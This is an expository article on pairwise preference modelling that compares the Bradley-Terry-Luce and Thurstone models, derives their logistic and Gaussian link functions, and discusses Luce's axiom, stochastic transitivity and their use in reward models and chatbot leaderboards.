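# Modelling pairwise preferences with a latent reward: the Bradley-Terry-Luce and Thurstone models and the choice of link function

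## From choices between two answers to a hidden score

A pairwise preference model is a statistical model that turns choices between two things into numbers. A *rater*, who may be a person but is now often an AI system, reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The model uses many such choices to estimate a score for each answer, and the scores predict the outcomes of comparisons that nobody has made. The score is called a *latent reward* because it can't be observed directly and must be inferred from the choices alone.

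Two versions of this model are widely used, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model and Thurstone's Case V model. In both, the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' latent rewards. The models differ in the *link function*, the curve that converts this difference into a probability. The curve is logistic in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model and cumulative normal in Thurstone's.

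### Why raters compare instead of scoring

Marks out of 100 are hard to calibrate across raters. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) point out that some raters habitually mark high or low, and that these habits may drift over time. A harsh rater and a generous one can still agree on which of two answers is better.

A mark out of 100 carries far more information than a choice between two items, which is a single bit, and a list of marks can be sorted to give the comparisons. But direct choices could still be more accurate than comparisons derived from marks, unless people compare two items by first marking each one in their heads. Shah and colleagues tested this in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each experiment had 100 subjects, who were randomly assigned either to give numbers or to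 say which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both sets.

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
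| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

(Taglines and search relevance have no true answer, so "error" there means the share of answers on which subjects disagreed with one another.)

Comparing gave fewer errors in all seven tasks, though only slightly fewer for taglines. Some of the time saved probably came from subjects giving about half as many answers, since the comparing version showed the same items in pairs. If so, the time per answer fell clearly only for spelling and distances. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found that human annotators worked faster and agreed more with one another when they compared.

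AI judges show a similar pattern. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two AI judges assessed six candidate answers in each of 300 situations. They agreed on which of two answers was better in 74.6% of pairs when they scored each answer separately, and in 87.7% when they compared answers directly. Agreement with human judgement matters more, because two models can agree as a result of a shared bias, and here the gain was smaller. Direct comparisons matched the human majority 73% of the time, against 63–69% for separate scores. In *MENLO* (2025), a study of answer quality in 47 languages, AI judges graded more accurately when they saw both answers, even though they still had to give each answer its own grade. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from seeing a second answer, even when the judge doesn't have to pick the better one.

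Comparing is not always the better format. Shah and colleagues also proved that the error of the estimated scores shrinks at the same rate in both formats as judgements accumulate. Comparisons therefore give more accurate scores only when the noise in each one is low enough to make up for its providing only one bit of information. The theory only loosely bounds how low that is, so they recommend running a small pilot on items with known true values and measuring the noise in both formats. Such a pilot is hard to run on chatbot answers, which rarely have a known true value.

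Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes training on relative rankings as the common practice, with ratings mostly kept as metadata. Raters often record how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers typically reduce this to "A" or "B" before training. The label is also purely relative, so the preferred answer may be wrong too, only less bad than the other.

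### The general formula

Turning comparisons into numbers takes a latent reward for every item, a link function, and a rule for fitting the rewards to the data. The first two fit in one line:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = F\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

Here P(A over B) is the pairwise preference probability, the chance that a rater who compares A with B picks A. The numbers r(A) and r(B) are the latent rewards, and F is the link function, a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the difference r(A) − r(B) grows. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the differences, so the zero point is arbitrary. Analysts commonly fix it by making the rewards sum to zero.

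Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, divide the difference in reward by a noise scale σ. When σ is large, raters are erratic, and even a big difference moves the probability only a little. The data determine only the ratio of the difference to σ. Most users set σ to 1, so rewards are measured in units of the raters' noise.

The curve must also satisfy F(d) + F(−d) = 1 for every difference d. If A beats B with probability 0.8, then B beats A with probability 0.2, and the formula should give these same probabilities whichever answer comes first. Two equal rewards therefore give F(0) = 1/2. Raters can violate this symmetry by favouring whichever answer they read first, so *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* averages each comparison over both orders and *MENLO* randomises the order.

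The logistic link is

$$F(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

and it gives the reward difference a simple reading. The odds of A over B are P(A over B) divided by P(B over A), and under this link the logarithm of the odds, or *log-odds*, is exactly r(A) − r(B). The Gaussian link is F(d) = Φ(d), where Φ(d) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of d. It has no equally simple formula, but any statistics package computes it. (Readers who go to the literature should watch the terminology. Some authors reserve "link" for the inverse curve, which runs from probabilities back to differences: the *logit* for the logistic case and the *probit* for the Gaussian.)

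An example shows how the choice of link function affects predictions. Suppose 75% of raters prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and nobody has compared A with C. Under the logistic link, each preference corresponds to a reward difference of 1.10, measured in log-odds. These add up to 2.20, which predicts that 90% of raters will prefer A to C. Under the Gaussian link, each difference is 0.67, the sum is 1.35, and the prediction is 91%. The rewards differ because the two links use different units, but the predictions are almost the same. If both preferences are 95% instead, the logistic link predicts that C will be preferred to A about once in 360 comparisons, while the Gaussian link predicts about once in 2,000.

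With more than a handful of comparisons, no set of rewards reproduces every observed percentage exactly, so we need a fitting rule to choose one. The *likelihood* of a set of rewards is the probability that the formula, using those rewards, gives to the choices the raters made. The usual rule, maximum likelihood, selects the rewards for which this probability is highest.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate noise from observed choices. *Elo-Evolve* (2026), which proposes a method of training language models through comparisons, does this with Thurstone's model to measure how noisy an AI judge is. When two answers differed in quality by one step, the judge picked the better one 55.1% of the time. The Gaussian curve reaches 55.1% at a difference of about 0.13 units of noise, so one unit of noise equals 7.85 steps. Pairs two and three steps apart gave noise scales of 5.80 and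 8.13 steps. Case V allows only one noise scale, but with a few hundred comparisons in each group, the estimates may differ by chance. The paper reports 4.5 times less noise than with absolute scoring, but this figure comes from its own analysis in support of the method it proposes.

### A short history

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a specimen of handwriting. An observer who compares the same two specimens twice does not always give the same verdict, and *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) made this inconsistency the basis of measurement. Each specimen produces a reaction that varies from one occasion to the next. If two specimens lie close together on the scale, their reactions often change order, so the proportion of reversals shows how far apart they are. Thurstone defined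 the scale's spacing so that the reactions follow a normal distribution, acknowledging that the scale was "at best an artificial construct". Years later, in *The Measurement of Value*, he called the scale's unit of measurement "frankly subjective".

Thurstone stated his law in five cases, adding simplifying assumptions at each step. Modern writers usually use "the Thurstone model" to mean Case V, in which every specimen fluctuates by the same amount. Thurstone thought Case V suited to "rather coarse scaling" and expected Case IV, which lets the fluctuations differ somewhat between specimens, to be more useful.

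The logistic version has a separate origin in chess. In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo gave each player a positive number for playing strength (*Spielstärke*) and set the chance of a win equal to the player's strength divided by the sum of the two players' strengths. If we take the logarithms of these strengths as latent rewards, Zermelo's rule becomes the logistic formula. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same model independently in 1952, in work on paired comparisons, and it was named after them. Luce's name was added because in 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the model from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer.

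*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen derivations of the logistic version, from entropy maximisation to the playground game of conkers. It opens with Hamilton's memory of being asked, at his first conference as a doctoral student, why he would choose Bradley-Terry over Thurstone, and managing only a vague answer about simplicity. Hamilton and colleagues also note that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice. The derivations make the formula attractive and convenient, but they are not evidence that a particular group of raters behaves as it requires.

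### Where the models are used now

The largest current use is in training language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers collect preferences between pairs of its answers and use them to train a *reward model*, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the latent reward. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that produces this number. Lambert calls the version with the logistic link the most common kind. The developers then adjust the original language model, called the *policy* in reinforcement learning, so that its answers earn higher rewards. The policy defines a probability distribution over the answers to a prompt.

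Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy to the preference data in one stage, without a separate reward model. Its training loss still uses the logistic curve.

The third use is ranking the language models themselves. On the public site Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), users see answers from two models and vote. The items compared here are whole models, and each model's latent reward summarises how well it does across all users' prompts.

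These uses lead to very different data. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists a Chatbot Arena dataset with 136,000 comparisons among 53 models, an average of roughly 100 for every possible pair. It also lists HH-RLHF, a well-known dataset for training reward models, with 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 answers, where each answer appears in only one comparison. Separate scores for these answers would be meaningless, since nothing links one pair to the next. Fang and colleagues explain that the method works because one function produces all the scores, so what the network learns from one pair carries over to others. But because each answer appears only once, a check like the one with A, B and C above, which is straightforward on a leaderboard, has no direct counterpart in such training data.

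### The decisions, in order

Fitting one of these models, or checking someone else's, involves a series of decisions, and software defaults often determine several of them before the user notices.

1. What makes raters' choices vary? An account of the noise in a judgement implies a particular curve, and a curve implies an account of the noise.
2. Which assumptions are tolerable? A single score per answer rules out circular preferences, for instance, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.
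3. How to fit the scores. Maximum likelihood is the standard rule, but it has no finite solution for an item that wins every comparison.
4. Whether to use the logistic link, the Gaussian link or some other curve. The example above suggests that lopsided preferences are where this matters most.
5. How to test the fitted model against choices it has not seen.
6. What to repair. Arena lets users declare a tie, which the basic formula has no room for, and some raters click carelessly or simply want different things.
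7. What to use the scores for. A leaderboard may need only their order. Training a policy also draws on the size of the differences, and those sizes depend on the curve.

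## How the logistic and Gaussian curves arise from noisy judgement

Both links come from one picture of a comparison. A rater's impression of an answer is the answer's latent reward plus a random error, and the rater picks the answer that makes the stronger impression. If $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ are the errors, the rater picks A when

$$r(A) + \varepsilon_A > r(B) + \varepsilon_B$$

This happens when the difference between the errors, $\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A$, is smaller than the reward difference d = r(A) − r(B). So

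$$P(A \text{ over } B) = F(d) = P(\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A < d)$$

The link function is therefore the cumulative distribution of the difference between two errors. Normal errors give the Gaussian link, while the logistic link comes from errors with a less familiar distribution, the Gumbel.

### Thurstone's law and its five cases

Thurstone took the errors to be normal. In the full version of his law each item's error has its own standard deviation, and the errors of two items in the same comparison may be correlated. The difference between two such errors is also normal, so with standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and correlation ρ,

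$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}}\right)$$

An ambiguous item strikes the rater differently each time, so it has a large standard deviation and makes every comparison that includes it noisier. Thurstone wrote the equation the other way round because he wanted to calculate rewards from percentages. He looked up the point on the standard normal curve that matches the observed percentage (0.67 for 75%) and multiplied it by the square root.

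Nobody can fit this version as it stands. If each pair has its own correlation, every observed percentage adds another unknown, so there are always more unknowns than equations. The five cases add assumptions that make the problem first solvable and then easy.

| Case | What it assumes | Standard deviation of the error difference |
|---|---|---|
| I | One rater judges each pair many times; ρ is the same for every pair | $\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B}$ |
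| II | Many raters judge each pair once; their impressions of an item are normal across the group | As in Case I |
| III | ρ is zero | $\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$ |
| IV | The standard deviations differ only a little | About $0.707(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$ |
| V | The standard deviations are all equal to σ | $\sigma\sqrt{2}$ |

Case I needs at least five items, which give ten percentages for nine unknowns. For Case III, Thurstone had to argue that the correlation is small, and he described two opposing effects on it. A rater in a generous mood thinks better of both handwriting specimens, which raises the correlation. Contrast lowers it, because a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse. He thought contrast was slight for complicated items such as handwriting. Case IV replaces the square root with a sum, which made the arithmetic easier to do by hand.

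Under Case V the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Thurstone measured rewards in units of σ, so his equation contains the factor 1.4142. The formula Φ(d) uses the standard deviation of the *difference* as its unit, which makes rewards fitted to the same data smaller by that factor. Rewards from different papers or packages may therefore need converting to the same unit before they are compared.

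Assuming equal standard deviations can distort the scale. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone works through an example with three specimens, in which B's standard deviation is 1.5 times A's, and C's is 1.5 times B's. B lies one of A's standard deviations above A, and C lies one of B's above B. The gap from B to C is therefore 1.5 times the gap from A to B, yet in both pairs 71% of judgements favour the better specimen. Case V, which assumes equal standard deviations, would turn those equal percentages into equal gaps and predict that C beats A 87% of the time, compared with 85% under the full law. Such an error is easy to miss in the predictions but much larger in the rewards. Thurstone warned that the equal-dispersion assumption "should not be made without experimental test", and his *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* describes a criterion for deciding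 between Case III and Case V.

Assuming zero correlation is less of a problem. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) shows that if every pair has the same correlation ρ, the error difference has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)), and no choice data can distinguish this from uncorrelated errors with a smaller σ. For example, if a generous mood raises both of a rater's impressions equally, its effect cancels out when the rater compares them. Correlation causes problems only when it differs between pairs, as in the bus example below.

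### Gumbel errors give the logistic link

The standard Gumbel distribution (Yellott calls it the double exponential) has the cumulative function

$$P(\varepsilon \le x) = \exp\left(-e^{-x}\right)$$

The standard Gumbel distribution peaks at zero and has a long right tail, so a rater with Gumbel errors sometimes greatly overrates an answer but rarely greatly underrates one. Its standard deviation is 1.28.

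To get the link, write $v_A = e^{r(A)}$ and $v_B = e^{r(B)}$. These are the positive strengths of Zermelo's chess model.

1. A's impression is r(A) plus the error. The chance that it is at most x is $\exp(-v_A e^{-x})$.
2. Differentiating gives the density of A's impression at x, which is $v_A e^{-x}\exp(-v_A e^{-x})$.
3. If A's impression is x, A wins when B's impression is below x, which has probability $\exp(-v_B e^{-x})$. The errors are independent, so we multiply this by the density and integrate over every x:

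$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} v_A e^{-x} \exp\left(-(v_A + v_B)e^{-x}\right) dx$$

4. Substituting $t = e^{-x}$ leaves an elementary integral:

$$\int_0^{\infty} v_A e^{-(v_A + v_B)t}\, dt = \frac{v_A}{v_A + v_B} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The last expression is the logistic link. The two exponentials merged in step 3 because both errors have the same scale. If that scale is s instead of 1, d/s replaces d in the curve. If the scales differ, the exponentials don't merge and the difference between the errors is no longer logistic. So the logistic model, like Thurstone's Case V, assumes that every item is equally ambiguous.

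Hamilton and colleagues report an argument, published by Thompson and Singh in 1967, for why a rater's errors might follow the lopsided Gumbel distribution. It assumes that an impression results from many small stimuli. If the rater averages them, the impression is approximately normal and the comparison follows Thurstone's model. If the rater goes by the strongest one, the impression follows one of three extreme-value distributions, all of which lead to the Bradley-Terry formula. The Gumbel arises when the individual stimuli are normal, lognormal, logistic or exponential. On this account, a rater who weighs up a whole essay would produce the Gaussian link, and one who goes by its best passage would produce the logistic. This helps in remembering the two models, though it's hard to see how anyone would check which of the two a rater is doing.

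Thurstone was unlikely to have thought of the Gumbel distribution. He published the law of comparative judgement in 1927, and Yellott notes that the Gumbel became prominent in statistics only in 1928, when Fisher and Tippett studied the distribution of maxima.

### Luce's choice axiom

Luce derived the same formula without referring to errors or hidden impressions. His axiom restricts only the probabilities of observable choices, and it applies to choices among any number of options.

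Suppose that people who can have coffee, tea or milk choose them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The axiom treats the choice as if it had two stages. The chance of coffee from the full menu must equal the chance that the choice falls on a hot drink (80%), multiplied by the chance of coffee when only coffee and tea are on offer. That last chance must therefore be 62.5%. In general, for any smaller menu S within the full menu T,

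$$P_T(i) = P_S(i) \times \sum_{k \in S} P_T(k)$$

*A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) notes that this is equivalent to requiring that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. If coffee is chosen over tea at odds of 5 to 3 when milk is also on offer, the odds must still be 5 to 3 when it isn't. Economists call this property *independence from irrelevant alternatives*.

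The ratio formula follows in one step. Let $v_i$ be the probability of choosing item i from the full menu, and divide both sides of the axiom by the sum:

$$P_S(i) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{k \in S} v_k}$$

Only the ratios of the v's matter, so multiplying them all by the same positive constant leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. With two options, Luce's rule is Zermelo's rule, which gives the logistic link. Luce's theorem also assumes that every option has some chance of winning in every pair. An option that never wins would need a strength of zero, so its reward, the logarithm of its strength, would not be finite.

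Data on pairs can't show what happens when the menu changes, but they can still be used to check one consequence of Luce's axiom. Since $v_A/v_C$ is $v_A/v_B$ times $v_B/v_C$, odds must multiply. If A beats B by 3 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A must beat C by 9 to 1, which is the 90% that the logistic link predicted in the earlier example. Conversely, any set of pair probabilities whose odds multiply like this can be fitted by giving each item a reward and using the logistic link. Adams and Messick proved in 1957 that no other curve fits such probabilities, apart from a rescaled logistic, so for data on pairs Luce's axiom and the logistic link are the same hypothesis.

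Hamilton and colleagues collect several more routes that involve no noise. One comes from Bühlmann and Huber (1963), who asked what follows if each item's total number of wins contains all the information about the rewards. Take a set of results in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, and reverse all three. Every item still has the same number of wins, so the two sets of results must be equally probable:

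$$P(A \text{ over } B)\,P(B \text{ over } C)\,P(C \text{ over } A) = P(B \text{ over } A)\,P(C \text{ over } B)\,P(A \text{ over } C)$$

If a model needs only each item's win total to estimate the rewards, then the odds that A beats C must equal the odds that A beats B times the odds that B beats C. This rule implies the logistic link, so an analyst who wants such a model must use that link.

The logistic curve can also be derived using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Among all tables of probabilities that reproduce each item's observed number of wins, the logistic table has the highest entropy, which roughly means that it requires the fewest assumptions beyond those totals. Many statisticians find this argument persuasive, but Luce doubted that the principle of maximum entropy applied to choices.

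These two arguments concern what the analyst wants from a model. The Rasch model of examinations provides an argument closer to what a rater might do. In this model, the log-odds of passing a test equal the candidate's ability minus the test's difficulty. If candidates A and B take the same test and we count only the tests that exactly one of them passes, the difficulty cancels, and the probability that A was the one who passed is a logistic function of A's ability minus B's. A rater who asks whether each answer is good enough would fit the same pattern, whether the standard is harsh or lenient. However, the derivation discards cases where both answers pass or both fail. If a rater who must pick one guesses in those cases, the resulting curve is flatter than the derivation implies.

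### What pairs cannot reveal about the noise

Gumbel errors imply the logistic link. The converse fails, and Yellott's paper establishes how far it fails. His theorem concerns models that meet three conditions:

- Each item's impression is its reward plus an error, and the rater picks the item with the largest total.
- The errors are independent and all have the same distribution.
- The difference between two errors has a continuous distribution function that rises strictly along the whole line, so no reward difference, however large, makes a choice certain.

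Suppose an experiment measures the choice probabilities for every pair and every triple from a set of at least three items. A model in this class is then equivalent to Luce's axiom if and only if its errors follow a Gumbel distribution, with any location and scale. If the experiment measures only pairs, some other error distributions also make the model equivalent to the axiom.

The simplest counterexample is a reversed Gumbel distribution, with its long tail on the left. The difference between two reversed errors has the same logistic distribution as before, so all the pair probabilities are unchanged. Stranger alternatives include one that Laha constructed in 1964, which Yellott cites. Its formula would fill at least a page, and Yellott didn't expect anyone to want it as a theory of choice.

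Choices from three items do separate these models. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, A beats C 75% of the time, and B and C are evenly matched. When raters choose the best of all three, they should pick A 60% of the time under Gumbel errors, 62% under normal errors, and 64% under reversed Gumbel errors. Telling 60% from 62% would take several thousand choices.

The Gaussian link is a partial exception. Cramér proved in 1936 that if the difference between two independent errors is exactly normal, each error must be normal too. In principle, we could therefore infer the error distribution from pair data that followed the Gaussian curve perfectly, but we would have to know the curve exactly, which is impossible with real data. Yellott mentions a large collection of pair comparisons that Dawkins published in 1969. Thurstone's model, Luce's axiom and Dawkins' own threshold model all fitted it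 very well, although Dawkins' model implies a different curve from the other two.

Cramér's theorem also assumes that the errors are independent, which no choice experiment can confirm. Adding the same random quantity to every impression leaves every choice unchanged, whatever that quantity's distribution, but it makes the errors correlated and possibly far from normal. This holds for choices from larger menus as well as from pairs, so even Yellott's result about triples identifies Gumbel errors only if we assume independence.

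A good logistic fit to pairwise preferences is therefore evidence for the logistic curve but almost no evidence for Gumbel errors. This doesn't matter if the model only predicts pairs, but it does if someone uses rewards fitted to pairs to predict which of several answers a rater will choose. It also matters when raters pick the *worst* of several answers, because picking the smallest total is the same as picking the largest after reversing the signs of the rewards and errors. Luce proved that no single error distribution satisfies his axiom for both best and worst choices, unless all the items are equally good.

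Yellott also found a weaker assumption that singles out the Gumbel. If a menu of one coffee, one tea and one milk is replaced with k identical cups or glasses of each, it seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee shouldn't change. When each cup or glass gets its own independent error, the choice is between the best of the k coffees, the best of the k teas and the best of the k milks. The maximum of k Gumbel errors is a Gumbel error shifted upwards by log k. This shift is the same for all three drinks, so the choice probabilities don't change. No other error distribution has this property. With normal errors, the maxima vary less as k grows, so the most popular drink is chosen increasingly often.

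### The red bus and the blue bus

The standard objection to Luce's axiom is an example about choosing transport, which *Models with Multiple Choices* traces to the economist Daniel McFadden in 1974. In Bierlaire's version, in *Nested logit*, travellers care only about travel time, and a car and a red bus take equally long, so half drive and half take the bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical apart from its colour.

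All three options have the same strength, so the ratio formula gives each of them a third of the travellers. But a second bus that differs only in colour is unlikely to take a third of the drivers off the road. Half the travellers should still drive, and the others should split between the two buses. Adding the second bus therefore changes the odds of car against red bus from 1:1 to 2:1. Under the axiom, the added option should not affect these odds, so the axiom is false.

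Changing the curve doesn't solve this problem, though it is often described as a problem with the logistic model. If the three rewards are equal, independent normal errors also give each option a probability of one third, by symmetry, and so does any other error distribution that the three options share. The problem comes from assuming that the errors are independent. Whatever makes a traveller dislike buses on a particular day applies to both colours, so the two buses' errors are correlated with each other but not with the car's. Transport researchers address this by letting similar options share part of their error, as in the nested logit model.

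The pairwise choices don't reveal this violation of the axiom. Car against red bus, car against blue bus and red bus against blue bus are all 50:50, as the logistic link requires. So the example refutes the axiom as a general law about menus, but it isn't evidence against the logistic link for those pairs.

In Thurstone's full law, a high correlation between two errors shrinks the noise in their comparison. Suppose that, at a given reward gap, raters choose the better answer 55% of the time when errors are uncorrelated. If the correlation is 0.99, they choose it 90% of the time at the same gap, because the standard deviation of the difference falls to a tenth. For example, if two drafts of an essay differ only in one corrected mistake, raters will nearly always prefer the corrected draft, yet both drafts may do about equally well against a completely different essay. No single curve applied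 to reward differences, whether logistic or Gaussian, can reproduce that pattern. A dataset that mixes near-duplicates with unrelated answers may show this pattern.

Fang and colleagues attribute the axiom's continued use to its mathematical tractability. In Germán Rodríguez's view, whether the other options are irrelevant depends on the nature of the choices.

### One wavering rater or many firm ones

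So far "error" has meant any randomness in an impression. Thurstone used two accounts of where it comes from. In his Case I, a single rater's judgement varies between occasions, and P(A over B) is the share of occasions on which A wins. In Case II, many raters judge each pair once, and P(A over B) is the share of raters who pick A. His *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* applies Case V to a group of observers who each gave a single judgement.

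Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe the second account for language model training. Each answer has a fixed reward, and each rater adds a personal bias to it. Given those biases, the rater's choice is deterministic, and it is random to us only because we don't know which rater we'll get. If the difference between a rater's biases for the two answers follows a standard logistic distribution across the population, the result is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, and if it follows a standard normal distribution, the result is Thurstone's.

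The logistic version can hold for every pair among three answers at once. If the answers' biases are independent Gumbel variables with a common scale, the difference between any two of them is logistic. The difference between the first and the third is the sum of the other two differences, and the sum of two independent logistic variables isn't logistic, but Sun and colleagues point out that these two differences are not independent, since both involve the middle answer. They also point out that the wavering account leads to the same model.

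Most preference datasets for reward models have one label per pair, given by one rater from a large pool. The many-raters account fits such data more naturally, because it treats the probability as the share of the pool that would pick A and the label as a draw from that pool. The wavering account defines the probability in terms of repeat judgements that nobody collected. But both accounts give the label the same probability, so they lead to the same likelihood and the same fitted rewards, and the dataset can't be used to distinguish them.

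The meaning of a reward depends on whether individual raters waver or hold firm preferences that differ from one another. Suppose the model gives A a 90% chance of being preferred to B. If raters waver, they all tend to prefer A, and the other 10% of labels are slips that a developer would be happy for the model to ignore. If raters are firm, one in ten consistently prefers B.

To find out whether the noise comes from a rater's wavering or from personal biases that differ between raters, the developer has to collect repeated judgements of the same pair, both from the same rater at different times and from several raters. The developer will probably find both sources. If both are normal, their sum is normal, and Case V still holds with a larger σ. But if both are Gumbel, their sum is not Gumbel, and the combined link is no longer exactly logistic.

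Neither account fits every dataset. If a single AI judge labels everything and always gives the same verdict on the same pair, there are no differences between raters and no wavering. The error term then stands for whatever influences the verdicts but is missing from the fitted rewards. With human raters, the many-raters account requires biases that look like independent draws from one smooth distribution. Thurstone thought this assumption safe for handwriting provided the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" for or against particular features. Raters are split this way if half love long answers and half hate them, and they then differ in the rewards themselves.

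## What a single curve assumes about the reward

The formula P(A over B) = F(r(A) − r(B)) holds only if raters' choices follow a fairly rigid pattern, whether the choices vary because individual raters waver or because raters disagree with each other. If the choices don't fit this pattern, changing the curve F rarely helps, because most of the assumptions below come with every increasing link function.

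### Small cases that break the formula

Giving each answer a single number rules out circular preferences, but a rater who applies the same rule every time can still have them. For example, a rater who picks whichever answer wins on at least two of accuracy, clarity and brevity can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
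| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

A rater may prefer response A to B for its accuracy and clarity, B to C for its accuracy and brevity, and C to A for its clarity and brevity. The rewards would then have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a milder example, in which a rater prefers a cautious medical answer to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label doesn't show how much the rater values caution or concision, so a reward model's estimate of the trade-off between them has to come from other comparisons.

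Even when raters agree on a clear order, the probabilities may not depend only on differences in reward. Suppose raters compare four answers to a maths question: correct and polite (A), correct and curt (B), wrong and polite (C), and wrong and curt (D). If each beats the next one down 70% of the time, the four rewards are equally spaced. A is then as far above C as B is above D, so A should beat C exactly as often as B beats D, which is 84% of the time under the logistic link. But if politeness disguises errors, A might beat C only 80% of the time while B beats D 95% of the time, and no spacing of the rewards or choice of curve can reproduce those figures alongside the 70% rates.

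The formula also assumes the same noise in every pair. Let A be a good plain answer, B a weaker plain answer, and C a joke that some raters find witty and others silly. B and C split the raters evenly, so the formula gives them equal rewards and predicts that A will do equally well against either. But if reactions to the joke have three times the standard deviation of reactions to the plain answers, and errors are normally distributed, A could win 76% of its comparisons with B and only 62% of those with C. The corrected essay draft in the previous section broke the formula in a similar way, through correlated errors.

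A rater who favours whichever answer comes first breaks the requirement that F(0) = 1/2. If first place adds one unit of reward on the logistic scale, the first of two equally good answers wins 73% of the time. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results brings equal answers back to 50%, but it flattens the curve elsewhere. An answer that is 2 units better wins 84% of the averaged comparisons instead of the 88% it would win without the bias, and a logistic fit would estimate the gap as 1.67 units. An analyst who has recorded the order can avoid this by estimating the bonus for first place as an extra parameter, as sports analysts do with home advantage.

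Finally, the other answers on the screen must not affect how often raters prefer one answer to another. Suppose raters split evenly between a concise answer and a thorough one. If they also see a second concise answer that contains an error, the first concise answer may look better by comparison and beat the thorough one 65% of the time. The same pair then has two probabilities, but the formula allows only one. Developers who ask raters to rank several answers at once and then split the ranking into pairs are relying on this effect being small.

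### Differences must add up

The assumptions together have a consequence that involves only probabilities. The reward difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. Write p_AB for P(A over B), and let F⁻¹ be the inverse curve, which turns a probability back into a reward difference. Then

$$F^{-1}(p_{AC}) = F^{-1}(p_{AB}) + F^{-1}(p_{BC})$$

This is the *additivity rule*. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves it for any smooth, strictly increasing curve that runs from 0 to 1 and satisfies F(d) + F(−d) = 1. Both the logistic and the Gaussian link meet these conditions.

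Under the logistic link, F⁻¹(p) is the log-odds, so the rule becomes the multiplication of odds that Luce's axiom requires:

$$\frac{p_{AC}}{1-p_{AC}} = \frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} \times \frac{p_{BC}}{1-p_{BC}}$$

The odds of C over A are the reciprocal of the odds of A over C, so the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A multiply to 1. The same is true of a loop of any length, because the rewards cancel. Under another link, the values of F⁻¹ at the preference probabilities around a loop add up to zero.

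The rule can fail without any circular preference. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 50% of the time. The product of the odds around the loop is 1.5 × 1.5 × 1 = 2.25. To satisfy the rule, A would have to beat C 69% of the time under either link.

The number of these constraints grows quickly with the number of items. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pair probabilities but only n − 1 free rewards, since the zero point is arbitrary. The 53 language models in the Chatbot Arena dataset have 1,378 possible pairs and 52 free rewards, which leaves 1,326 independent constraints that the data can violate. Fitting software returns 53 rewards whether or not the data satisfy these constraints. A later section covers tests of whether an open loop is more than chance.

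### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

*Stochastic transitivity* extends the idea of a consistent ranking to choices that involve chance. It comes in several strengths. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time.

- *Weak* stochastic transitivity requires that A beats C at least half the time.
- *Strong* stochastic transitivity requires that A beats C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C.

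Any increasing link implies the strong form. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then r(A) − r(B) and r(B) − r(C) are both zero or more. Their sum, r(A) − r(C), is at least as large as either of them, so p_AC is at least as large as p_AB and p_BC because F is increasing. The strong form implies the weak one, since p_AB and p_BC are both at least 1/2.

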